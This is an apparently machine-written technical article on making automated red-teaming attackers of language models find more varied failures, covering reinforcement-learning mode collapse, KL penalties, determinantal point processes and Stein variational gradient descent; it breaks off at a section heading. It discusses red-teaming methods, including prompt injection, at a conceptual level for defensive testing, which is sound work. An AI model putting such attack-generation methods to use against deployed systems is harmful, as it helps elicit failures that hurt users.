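# Diversity-enforcing samplers in automated red teaming of language models

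## Automated red teaming and why attackers repeat themselves

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. When the system is a language model, the attack is usually text, and the weakness is a response the developer does not want, such as an insult or a leaked phone number. People can write these attacks by hand, but slowly. Automated red teaming uses a program, often another language model, which can produce hundreds of thousands of them.

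Automated red-teaming programs tend to repeat themselves. Once one kind of attack works, training often produces more and more attacks of that kind and leaves other weaknesses untested. This is in large part due to the quantity that the programs maximise, as a calculation with ten numbers can show.

### The loop of attacker, target and judge

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) set out the basic design in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. An attacker writes test inputs, and the target, the model under test, answers each one. A judge, usually a classifier, decides whether each answer is a failure. The method needs no access to the inner workings of the target or the judge, so a developer can replace either one.

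The target in 2022 was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt, and the judge was a smaller model that recognised offensive language. At first the researchers had the attacker continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then tried to raise that rate. Reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and shifts towards outputs that scored well, raised it the most, to over 40% in the most aggressive setting. But in that setting the attacker kept returning to one theme that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

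To keep the attacker from producing only a single text, the team penalized it during training for drifting away from the starting model. The "invisible" questions appeared at the weakest penalty they tried. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those written by paid human adversaries.

Leading developers now run the same loop at a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that OpenAI trained with as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. It specialises in prompt injection, planting text in a web page or file so that a model reading it follows the attacker's instructions. GPT-Red can try a draft on the target, read the result and revise before submitting a final attack. The targets train alongside it and earn reward for resisting the attack and finishing their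 original task. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its precursors in training every production model since GPT-5.2. The paper says a good attacker should, among other requirements, not collapse to a single style.

### What the scores count

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as causing a failure. Some studies score one attempt per goal, and others score the best of many. For one untrained attacker, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, recorded a success rate of 4% over all single attacks, but at least one of eight attacks succeeded for 23% of the goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates fail for reasons like this. They add that a judge is only a stand-in, often a poor one, for the criterion the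 developer cares about.

However it is calculated, a success rate doesn't measure how much the failures differ. A failure mode is a group of failures that share a cause or an attack strategy. Perez and colleagues sorted the questions that caused failures into 100 clusters of similar wording, and some clusters pointed to a specific flaw, which was that the chatbot accepted premises it should have rejected. Coverage is the share of the target's failure modes that a set of attacks reaches. An attacker that succeeds nine times in ten can still have low coverage if its successes all fall within a small share of those modes.

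Nobody has a full list of a real model's failure modes, so researchers mostly measure diversity instead of coverage, meaning how much the attacks in a set differ from one another. High diversity does not guarantee high coverage, since a hundred attacks on different topics may all exploit one weakness.

To put a number on diversity, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding. This is a vector (a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them) that a neural network computes so that similar texts have nearby vectors. Cosine similarity then compares two vectors u and v by the angle between them:

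cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at a right angle, so their similarity is 0. Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each goal and averaged the cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) over all pairs of valid attacks for that goal. Before training, the average was 0.211.

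### Three families of attacker

Training attackers by reinforcement learning builds directly on the 2022 work. The attacker is a language model, and training adjusts its weights using the judge's verdict as the reward. Once trained, the attacker can write new attacks with little compute.

Search by mutation changes the attacks themselves and doesn't change the weights. Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, takes an attack from a pool, has auxiliary language models rewrite it, and repeats. It stores the attacks it finds in a quality-diversity archive, a grid of categories that keeps the best attack found for each cell. People have to design these categories beforehand, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiveR-CT*.

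Samplers that enforce variety build it into the rule for choosing attacks. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over whole sets in which a set's probability is proportional to the determinant of its matrix of pairwise similarities, so a set full of near-duplicates is improbable. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) moves a group of points (particles) towards a target distribution while a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two items, pushes them apart. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) brought GFlowNets to this task. A GFlowNet is a generator trained to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward, which keeps it from settling on the single best attack even though it has no repulsion between its outputs.

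### Why reward alone gives no reason to spread out

In reinforcement learning, an attacker model's policy is the probability distribution from which it draws its outputs, with a probability for every text it could write. Standard training maximises the policy's expected reward, which is the average of the rewards for those texts, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a target has ten failure modes, and attacks in them earn average rewards spaced evenly from 0.80 to 0.90. An attacker that divides its attempts equally among the modes earns 0.85 on average. Shifting probability from any other mode to the best one always raises this average, so the optimum puts all the probability on the best mode and earns 0.90. The attacker gains 0.05 but stops finding attacks in the other nine modes. The same argument applies within the best mode, where one text will score highest, so the exact optimum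 is an attacker that always writes that text.

This trade serves developers poorly. Zhao and colleagues observe that the difference between attacks scoring 0.96 and 0.83 on a toxicity classifier hardly matters in red teaming, since both expose a failure and the classifier is itself fallible. Yet maximizing expected reward favors the higher-scoring attack solely because of that difference.

Many judges give only a yes or a no, so every successful attack earns a reward of exactly 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a policy repeating one successful attack then has the same expected reward as a policy that spreads over all of them. Maximizing expected reward therefore favors neither.

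What breaks the tie is the way training proceeds. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that picks among outcomes and improves by small continuous steps. If p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage (its reward minus the current average), then for any two outcomes i and j

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

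If an attacker samples one mode with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.1, and both always succeed while everything else fails, the average reward is 0.3 and both modes have an advantage of 0.7. The products on the right-hand side are 0.14 and 0.07, so the more probable mode extends its lead even though the two are equally good. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable. Their claim applies to idealised updates that maximise expected reward alone, and adding a penalty term to the objective changes the optimum.

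Neither of the two training algorithms that recur in this literature stops attackers from repeating themselves. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits each update. Once the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO, has the model write a group of outputs for the same prompt and computes each output's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. In a group of 16 attacks with four successes, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. These values are the same whether the four successes are copies of one attack or four unrelated attacks. Tava, who trained attackers with GRPO and a yes-or-no reward, notes that the objective contains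 no explicit term for diversity.

### What a penalty changes

The standard remedy is to subtract something from the reward when the policy becomes too narrow or strays too far. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one option has all the probability and about 2.3 when ten options share it equally. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy p from a reference policy q is

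KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

The KL penalty is zero when the distribution p matches the reference q, and it grows as p puts weight where q has little. In red teaming, the reference is normally the language model from which training started, and the penalty also keeps attacks close to natural language. The penalty is closely related to an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a work on training models that grade reasoning steps, splits a KL penalty into an entropy bonus plus a term that favours whatever the reference already favours. With a uniform reference, only the entropy bonus matters.

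If β is the weight of the KL penalty and r the reward, the best policy is no longer a single point. It is

p*(x) ∝ q(x) exp(r(x) / β)

In the toy case with a uniform reference, the shares come out as follows.

| Penalty weight β | Best mode (0.90) | Second-best mode | Worst mode (0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.7% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.01 | 67.1% | 22.1% | 0.003% |
| 0.001 | 99.9985% | 0.0015% | practically zero |

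So a strong penalty does spread the attacks across modes. But at β = 0.01, the attacker would have to write about 33,000 attacks, on average, to get one in the worst mode, even though that mode makes the target fail nearly as reliably as the best. A generator that samples attacks in proportion to their reward would put 10.6% of them in the best mode and 9.4% in the worst.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the collapse comes from an exponential. The ratio between the probabilities of two options with the same reference probability is exp(gap in reward / β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty, so a small gap produces an enormous ratio when β is small. They give 0.001 as an example of a weight low enough to leave effectively one solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes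 from the same formula that the penalty prevents collapse, because every option keeps a nonzero probability. Both statements are correct, but GX-Chen and colleagues' reading is the useful one for red teaming because an attacker will almost never sample an option whose probability is one in 10⁴³.

A different problem arises when two modes earn equal reward. If the reference model writes one kind of attack a hundred times as often as the other, the optimal policy keeps that ratio whatever β is, so lowering the penalty doesn't make the rare kind more common, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress. The attacker therefore still tends to miss the attacks that the model it started from rarely wrote.

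Real training may not reach the optimum. With a yes-or-no judge, the ideal policy approaches the starting model restricted to its successful outputs as β shrinks, which would preserve a good deal of variety. Dymetman argues that a neural network usually cannot represent that policy exactly, and that a small β favours the narrow policies among those it can represent. In his toy example, one policy keeps almost the ideal spread over three valid outputs and is valid 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. The narrow policy scores higher once β falls below roughly 0.06.

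### What a missed failure mode costs

In the ten-mode example, a developer who tests with the optimal attacker sees a success rate of 90%, trains the target to resist that attack, and tests again with the same attacker. The success rate falls to nearly zero, but the target still fails at least 80% of the time on each of the other nine modes, which the developer has neither fixed nor counted. In 2022, Perez and colleagues warned that automated red teaming would not find every failure, and that a test that finds no failures is evidence only about the kind of inputs tested.

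When developers use the attacks to train the target model, an attacker that repeats itself gives the model fewer kinds of failure to learn from. Tava (2026) notes this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a study where attacks became more alike while their success rose. Wallace and colleagues report that models trained on small collections of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets, and argue in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that choices about which harms to include shape both the tests and the guardrails that follow.

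The question is whether samplers that push their outputs apart, chiefly DPPs and SVGD, find more kinds of failure than attackers that use reinforcement learning or mutation. The evidence varies in strength. Proofs can establish how a sampler behaves when its assumptions hold, including the large assumption that its similarity function distinguishes failure modes. Measurement studies test whether a diversity score tracks coverage, and most other results are hard to interpret without that check. Direct experiments add repulsion to an attacker and count the failures it finds. Experiments in related tasks, such as testing self-driving software, can show that a mechanism works there, but not whether it transfers to language models. Training records show when reinforcement learning narrows an attacker's output, though they can't establish whether repulsion would have prevented this. Ranking the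 methods requires head-to-head comparisons with the same target, judge and number of attempts.

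## What the mathematics of determinantal point processes promises

A determinantal point process scores a set of candidate attacks as a whole, whereas expected reward scores each attack separately. Any set that contains two copies of the same attack scores zero. The idea comes from physics, where these distributions describe fermions, particles that repel one another. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) introduced the mathematics to computer scientists, with applications such as picking varied search results and choosing sentences for a summary.

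### From similarities to a probability

Suppose an attacker has already written N candidate attacks. The kernel matrix L has one row and one column for each of them. It has to be symmetric and positive semidefinite, which means that if you pick any group of attacks and keep only their rows and columns, the determinant of what remains is never negative. For a set Y of attacks, write L_Y for the block of L that belongs to them. An L-ensemble, the kind of DPP that machine learning mostly uses, gives that set the probability

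P(Y) = det(L_Y) / det(L + I)

where I is the identity matrix. The denominator equals the sum of det(L_Y) over every possible subset, including the empty one, whose determinant is 1 by convention. This is what makes the distribution usable. A pool of 100 candidates has about 10³⁰ subsets, but a single determinant gives the total.

Kulesza and Taskar split the kernel into two parts, L = Diag(q) S Diag(q). Here qᵢ is the quality of attack i (not the reference policy, which had the same letter earlier), and S is a matrix of similarities with ones on its diagonal. For red teaming, the quality could be the judge's score and the similarity could be the cosine between two embeddings. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so for any set Y

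det(L_Y) = det(Diag(q_Y)) · det(S_Y) · det(Diag(q_Y)) = (∏ qᵢ²) · det(S_Y)

For two attacks this comes to qᵢ² qⱼ² (1 − Sᵢⱼ²).

In an example with three attacks, A and B both have quality 0.9 and are nearly the same text, with a similarity of 0.95. C has quality 0.6, but its similarity to each of the others is only 0.2. A developer who ranks by quality and takes the top two gets A and B. The determinant for that pair is 0.9² × 0.9² × (1 − 0.95²), or about 0.064. For A and C it is 0.9² × 0.6² × (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.280, which is more than four times as large. The table gives each pair's determinant and the chance of drawing that pair when the sampler must return exactly two attacks. The last two columns repeat the calculation with C's quality lowered to 0.1.

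| Pair | Determinant (C at 0.6) | Chance | Determinant (C at 0.1) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.064 | 10% | 0.064 | 80% |
| A and C | 0.280 | 45% | 0.008 | 10% |
| B and C | 0.280 | 45% | 0.008 | 10% |

With C that weak, the near-duplicates are more likely to be selected. This reverses when C's quality reaches about 0.29. A DPP therefore sets how much extra quality can make up for a lack of variety, so it doesn't guarantee a varied sample.

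A yes-or-no judge removes the trade-off between quality and diversity. Every successful attack has quality 1 and every failed one has quality 0, so any set that includes a failure has a determinant of zero, and the sampler chooses among the successes only by how dissimilar they are. Expected reward, by contrast, is the same in this case whether the successful attacks are copies or unrelated.

### The determinant as a squared volume

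This also has a geometric explanation. Each attack can be represented as an arrow whose direction is its embedding and whose length is its quality, so each entry of L is the dot product of two arrows. Two arrows at an angle θ span a parallelogram with area qᵢ qⱼ sin θ. The square of that area is qᵢ² qⱼ² (1 − cos² θ), which is the earlier formula for two attacks. A and B are only 18 degrees apart, so they span a thin parallelogram, while A and C are 78 degrees apart and span one that is close to a rectangle.

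A third attack turns the parallelogram into a solid, whose volume depends on how far the tip of the third arrow is from the plane of the other two. For a set of any size, adding attack i multiplies the determinant by dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance from the tip of its arrow to the space spanned by the arrows already chosen. An exact copy of a chosen attack has a distance of zero, so adding it makes the determinant zero.

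The determinant is also zero when one attack's embedding is an exact mixture of two others. For example, if it lies midway between the embeddings of two unrelated attacks, all three lie in one plane, although no two are copies. In *Fast Greedy MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Process to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2017) count sensitivity to such mixtures as an advantage over methods that compare items two at a time. It probably is an advantage for recommending films, but this is less clear in red teaming, because an attack that combines two known tricks can succeed where each trick alone fails, and a developer would want to keep it.

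### Drawing a set exactly

The standard algorithm for sampling from a DPP uses the eigenvectors of L, so it doesn't have to list all the subsets. The eigenvectors are the directions that L stretches without turning, and each one's eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching.

1. Keep each eigenvector independently with probability λ / (1 + λ). The number kept is the size of the set.
2. Pick one attack. The probability of attack i is the sum of the squares of its entries in the kept eigenvectors, divided by the number of those eigenvectors.
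3. Replace the kept eigenvectors with a basis that has one vector fewer and in which every entry for the chosen attack is zero. Return to step 2 until none are left.

After step 3, the sampler can't choose the same attack again and is less likely to choose similar ones. The resulting set is an exact sample from the DPP.

The size of this set is random, which is awkward for a developer who can send only, say, 50 queries to the target. A k-DPP fixes the size at k by assigning zero probability to sets of any other size and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Its sampler differs only in step 1, which now selects exactly k eigenvectors.

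Finding the eigenvectors takes on the order of N³ operations. When the embeddings have D dimensions and D is much smaller than N, a sampler can instead use a D × D matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), which applies k-DPPs to text, gives the running time of this dual method as D²N + D³ + DNk, which grows only linearly with N. Developers who draw many sets from one pool can save more time. The tree-based sampler in *Scalable MCMC Sampling for Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2022) needs a single preparation step that takes ND² time, after which the time to draw each set grows only logarithmically with N. *Optimal Sublinear Sampling of Spanning Trees and Determinantal Point Processes* (2022) reduces the time for each further set to about k^ω, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ω is the exponent of the fastest known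 matrix multiplication (about 2.37).

*A Faster Sampler for Discrete Determinantal Point Processes* (2022) points out that the kept eigenvectors usually differ from one draw to the next, so a sampler has to redo part of its preparation. In practice, the eigenvalues tend to fall off quickly and the selection changes little.

Here are rough operation counts for choosing 10 attacks from 10,000 candidates with 384-dimensional embeddings, leaving out constant factors.

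| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Exact sampling from the full kernel | 10¹² |
| Exact sampling by the dual method | 1.6 × 10⁹ |
| Tree-based sampling, each set after preparation | 9 × 10⁷ |
| Greedy selection, with similarities already computed | 10⁶ |

These differences matter less for red teaming than they appear to. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* timed the stages and found that choosing from the pool took negligible time compared with writing it. A red-teaming run also has to query the target, which takes further time.

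### Choosing the most probable set

Many applications skip sampling and look for the one set with the largest determinant. Gillenwater, Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Near-Optimal MAP Inference for Determinantal Point Processes*, note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently for large pools. They explain that greedy algorithms are popular here because the logarithm of the determinant is submodular, which means that the amount an attack adds to the log-determinant can shrink as the set grows but never rise.

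A greedy algorithm starts with the attack of highest quality and repeatedly adds the one with the largest dᵢ². Chen, Zhang and Zhou found a way to update every dᵢ² after each choice instead of computing new determinants. In the three-attack example, d² starts as the squared quality, 0.81 for A and B and 0.36 for C. Suppose the algorithm takes A first. B loses 0.731, the part of its squared length that lies along A, and drops to 0.079. C loses only 0.014 and drops to 0.346, so the algorithm takes C next. Choosing k attacks this way takes on the order of k²N operations. In their tests, the method ran about 100 times faster than an earlier exact implementation and gave the same results.

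Greedy selection can miss the best set. Suppose we want two attacks and have three candidates. Two are unrelated and each have quality 0.95, while the third has quality 1 and an embedding midway between theirs. The greedy algorithm takes the third attack first and ends with a determinant of 0.45, whereas the two unrelated attacks would give 0.81. For k attacks, the known guarantee is only that the greedy determinant is at least the best one divided by (k!)². That divisor is about 10¹³ for ten attacks, so the case for greedy selection depends on how well it has worked in practice.

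Sampling and greedy selection can also give very different sets from the same kernel. In the example with C at 0.6, the greedy algorithm returns the same pair on every run. If that pair is A and C, repeated runs never include B, whereas repeated sampling soon would. Adding 100 weak attacks to the pool, each with quality 0.1 and unrelated to everything else, doesn't change the greedy choice. But there are so many pairs with a weak member that about 80% of the pairs a k-DPP draws contain at least one weak attack, even though each such pair is improbable on its own.

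Squaring all the qualities before building the kernel reduces that 80% to 7% and raises the chance of drawing the near-duplicates A and B from 2% to 19%. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* addresses this with a temperature that sharpens or flattens the qualities, using different ranges for sampling and greedy selection. The qualities can be sharp for sampling because it already spreads its choices, but they must be much flatter for greedy selection, which would otherwise pick near-copies of the best item.

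### Why the average distance is a poor substitute

A simpler way to favour variety is to maximise the average distance between pairs, but a few tight clusters can score well on this measure if they lie far apart.

Suppose there are two sets of four attacks, all of equal quality. In the clustered set, the attacks form two pairs of near-copies, with a similarity of 0.99 within each pair and 0.1 between attacks from different pairs. In the spread-out set, every two attacks have a similarity of 0.4. The clustered set is slightly more diverse by average cosine distance, at 0.603 compared with 0.600. But the determinant of its similarity matrix is only 0.0004, while that of the spread-out set is 0.475, about 1,200 times as large.

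*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports the same thing from a small experiment in which a language model was trained to recommend cities to travellers. Two cities dominated the answers when the measure of diversity was average distance, but the recommendations were more varied when it was the determinant.

As two outputs converge, the determinant approaches zero and its logarithm falls without limit, which destabilises training updates. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore use log det(L + I), and Kazimi, Dunlop and Yanardag (2025), in *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization*, do the same for video prompts. This keeps the score between 0 and k when the embeddings have length 1, but it also makes the repulsion much weaker. The determinant is 3 for two identical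 outputs and 4 for two unrelated ones, compared with 0 and 1 without the added matrix. Results from systems that use this version are therefore evidence about a milder penalty than the one in the definition of a DPP.

### What this could mean for coverage

The mathematics connects to failure modes only through the kernel. In the best case, the similarity is 1 for two attacks in the same failure mode and 0 for two attacks in different modes. Any set with two attacks from one mode then has a determinant of zero, so a k-DPP never selects it. If the pool contains ten modes, a k-DPP with k = 10 always returns one attack from each. If every mode were equally likely, ten independent draws would reach 6.5 modes on average.

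The advantage is smaller when k is less than the number of modes. Suppose 1,000 successful attacks fall into three modes, with 900 in one, 90 in another and 10 in the rarest. Two independent draws include the rarest mode about 2% of the time, and a k-DPP with k = 2 includes it about 11% of the time. The common modes still dominate because they supply more of the possible pairs. A sampler can correct for this by dividing each candidate's weight by the attacker's probability of writing it, as *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* does.

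### Limits

A DPP can only select from the pool it is given. At a KL penalty weight of 0.01, the ten-mode attacker described earlier wrote an attack in its worst mode about once in 33,000 tries. A pool of 1,000 candidates from that attacker would include such an attack about 3% of the time. Otherwise, no kernel could make the DPP select one. For the same reason, applying repulsion to finished candidates is weaker than applying it during the search for attacks, as some red-teaming systems do.

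*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* proves how quickly a larger pool helps. The theorem compares the sets drawn from a pool with those an ideal k-DPP would draw from all possible texts. The KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the actual one is at most

k²ρ / (N − k + 1)

ρ is 1 if the attacker writes texts in the same proportions as the ideal sampler would use them, and it grows as the proportions diverge. For sets of ten and a perfectly matched attacker, about 1,000 candidates bring the bound down to 0.1. For the ten-mode attacker, if the ideal sampler would use every mode equally often, ρ is about 490 and the same bound requires roughly half a million candidates. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error. But the theorem also assumes that the attacker has some chance of writing each text whose quality is nonzero, so enlarging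 the pool doesn't help if the attacker never writes a certain kind of attack.

The kernel can also limit how many attacks can be drawn at once. With D-dimensional embeddings and cosine similarity, L has a rank of at most D, so every set of more than D attacks has a determinant of zero. With 384-dimensional embeddings, this limit allows a draw of 50 attacks but rules out 1,000. A Gaussian kernel, which turns distance into similarity through an exponential, doesn't have this limit. Chen, Zhang and Zhou point out that cosine similarity also gives two embeddings that point in exactly opposite directions a determinant of zero, as if they were copies. To fix this, they use (1 + cosine) / 2 as the similarity.

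The scale of the qualities matters too, and a judge's scores come with no natural scale. Doubling every quality in the three-attack example raises the average size of a set drawn from the ordinary DPP from 0.9 to 1.6. It has no effect on a k-DPP, where the factor cancels. Cubing the qualities does affect a k-DPP. It leaves the ranking of the attacks as it was, but the near-duplicates A and B now have the largest determinant. Chen, Zhang and Zhou make the balance adjustable by maximising

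θ · Σ qᵢ + (1 − θ) · log det(S_Y)

with θ between 0 and 1. In the example, C is part of the best pair until θ passes about 0.88. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one value of θ to another, so a developer has to choose it by experiment.

The choice of embedding matters most for coverage. Suppose the similarity depended only on topic, with 1 for the same topic and 0 for different topics. Ten attacks that use one trick on ten topics would have the highest determinant possible for their qualities, even though they all belong to one failure mode. Two attacks on the same topic that exploit unrelated weaknesses would count as copies, so the sampler would never return them together. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* recommends a quick check before relying on an embedding, which is to edit texts in ways that matter for the task and see whether the embedding separates each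 edited version from its original.

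## What Stein variational gradient descent promises, and the difficulty of applying it to text

A determinantal point process can only select from attacks that already exist. Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) applies repulsion during the search, so in principle it could find attacks that no pool of candidates contains. But SVGD moves points through continuous space along gradients, and text is discrete.

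Liu and Wang (2016) introduced Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) as a tool for Bayesian statistics. The user supplies a target probability distribution p, and SVGD moves a set of particles until they resemble a sample from p. In red teaming, p would give high probability to texts that make the target model fail.

### Attraction and repulsion

At each step, every particle moves from x to x + εφ(x), where ε is the step size. With n particles x₁ to xₙ and a kernel k,

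φ(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, x) ∇log p(xⱼ) + ∇ⱼ k(xⱼ, x) ]

where ∇ⱼ is the gradient with respect to xⱼ.

The first term attracts particles towards regions of higher probability. The gradient of log p points in the direction in which probability rises fastest, and each particle follows a sum of the gradients at all the particles, weighted by the kernel so that nearer particles count more. The second term repels particles from each other. For the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²), it equals 2(x − xⱼ) k(xⱼ, x), which points from xⱼ towards x and so pushes the particle at x away from the one at xⱼ.

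The formula depends on p only through the gradient of its logarithm, so multiplying p by a constant doesn't change the result. This helps with attacks, because nobody can add up the scores of all possible texts to turn them into probabilities.

In one example, p is a standard normal distribution, so the gradient of log p at x is −x. Two particles start at 0.5 and 0.7, and the step size is 0.1. The kernel between the particles is exp(−0.04), or about 0.961.

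| | Particle at 0.5 | Particle at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | −0.500 | −0.700 |
| Other particle's gradient × 0.961 | −0.673 | −0.480 |
| Repulsion | −0.384 | +0.384 |
| φ (the sum divided by 2) | −0.778 | −0.398 |
| New position | 0.422 | 0.660 |

Both particles approach the centre, where the probability is highest, while the distance between them grows from 0.20 to 0.24. If each had followed only its own gradient, they would have moved to 0.45 and 0.63, and the distance would have shrunk to 0.18. After many steps the pair settles at about −0.63 and 0.63. A single particle has no neighbour to repel it, so it climbs to the peak and stays there.

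### In what sense the step is the steepest

Liu and Wang derived the update by asking which movement brings the particles closer to p fastest. Let q be the distribution of the particles, and suppose every point moves by εφ(x) for some function φ yet to be chosen. In one dimension, KL(q ‖ p) then falls at the rate

E[ φ(x) · (log p)′(x) + φ′(x) ]

where E is the average over q. The product is large when particles move towards higher probability. The derivative φ′ is positive wherever the movement stretches the cloud of particles, so the second part favours spreading out. When q equals p, the average is zero for every φ. This is an identity from the statistician Charles Stein, and it means that the particles have no reason to move further.

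The question only has an answer if the size of φ is limited, since doubling φ doubles the rate. SVGD uses the kernel to define this size. Sums of copies of the kernel, centred at different points, form a space of functions (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space) in which the value of φ at x equals the inner product of φ with the kernel centred at x. The rate can therefore be written as an inner product between φ and one fixed function. For a φ of a given size, the rate is largest when φ points in the same direction as that function, which is the SVGD update with an average over q in place of the average over particles.

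So the step is steepest only when its size is measured with the kernel. Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026) show in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* that limiting the average squared movement instead leads, by the same argument, to Langevin diffusion, an older sampling process. The diffusion's velocity depends on the density of q, which is unavailable. Using the kernel removes this dependence.

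The argument also assumes that the particles form a smooth distribution. A finite set of particles has no density, so its KL divergence from a continuous p is infinite before and after the step. According to the theory Liu and Wang cite, averages over the particles approach the right values as the number of particles n grows, with an error of order 1/√n.

Even when the particles match p perfectly, the repulsion spreads them out only as much as p itself is spread out. A natural choice of p for an attacker would be the best policy under a KL penalty. In the ten-mode example, a perfect SVGD sampler would then sample the worst mode exactly as rarely as reinforcement learning does at its optimum. A developer who wants the modes covered evenly has to choose a flatter p, for example one proportional to the reward.

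### Where the particles fail to spread

Two particles at the same point never separate, because the update depends only on position and so moves both identically at every step. With the kernel above, the push between them is zero. Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2017) note in *Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* that if every particle sits exactly on the peak of p, the algorithm has met its stopping condition. A DPP is stricter, since it never selects two copies. Near-copies drift apart in SVGD, though slowly at first. In the worked example, a gap of 0.01 would grow by about 20% per step.

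High dimensions cause more trouble in practice. Zhuo and colleagues ran SVGD on standard normal distributions with 50, 100 and 200 particles. The particles found the right mean, but their variance was too small, and the error grew with the number of dimensions. The reason lies in how a Gaussian kernel of width h pushes two particles at distance d. Whatever h is, the push along any one coordinate is at most

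(2/e) × (difference in that coordinate) / d²

If two particles differ by 1 in every coordinate, d² equals the number of dimensions D, so this limit is 0.74 in one dimension and 0.002 in 384 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings. The attraction has no such limit. For normally distributed particles, Zhuo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the repulsion that falls roughly as 1/√D.

The loss of variety is already large in 20 dimensions. In *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022), SVGD with a Gaussian kernel produced a variance of 0.35 where the correct value was 1, while a linear kernel gave 1.01. Liu and Wang (2018) had explained the linear kernel's accuracy in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent as Moment Matching*. Particles that have stopped moving reproduce certain averages exactly, and with a linear kernel and a normal target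 distribution these include the mean and variance. Matching these is a weak guarantee of coverage. In one dimension, 50 particles at −1 and 50 at 1 have the mean and variance of a standard normal, and a linear kernel would leave them there, although they occupy only two points.

Other repairs keep the Gaussian kernel. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) computes the repulsion on one-dimensional projections of the particles, and the particles kept the correct variance at every dimension tested. *Long-time asymptotics of noisy SVGD outside the population limit* (2024) adds random noise to each step and proves that the particles then don't collapse to single points. Some of the difficulty may be harder to remove, because *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026) finds that the guaranteed speed of convergence worsens exponentially with dimension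 unless p becomes smoother as dimension rises. This finding rests partly on a conjecture that the bound is tight.

For red teaming, the most serious failure of SVGD is that it can miss whole modes. The gradient gives only the slope at a particle's position, so it gives no information about a separate peak elsewhere. The repulsion between particles is also short-range. With the kernel from the example, the push is 0.38 at a distance of 0.2, peaks at 0.86 at a distance of about 0.7, and is less than 0.001 at a distance of 3.

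D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) tested this in *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* on distributions with known modes. On a line with five modes, every particle ended in the mode nearest the start. On a plane with a square grid of 16 modes, the particles reached only the nearest four. Varying the kernel width from 0.001 to 100 made no real difference. With annealing, SVGD found all the modes in both tests. Annealing starts the attraction close to zero and raises it to full strength, so that repulsion first scatters the particles. This amounts to starting with a very flat p and sharpening it. An attacker that begins from ordinary questions would probably need something similar, or its particles would tend to stay with the failure modes closest to those questions.

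The number of kernel values grows with the square of the number of particles, from 10,000 for 100 particles to a million for 1,000. Liu and Wang expected these values to require little computation compared with the gradients, and suggested that a few hundred particles may be enough. The kernel's share of the computation is even smaller in red teaming, where moving 100 particles through 500 steps, with one query per particle at each step, would take 50,000 queries to the target model.

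### Why a prompt has no gradient

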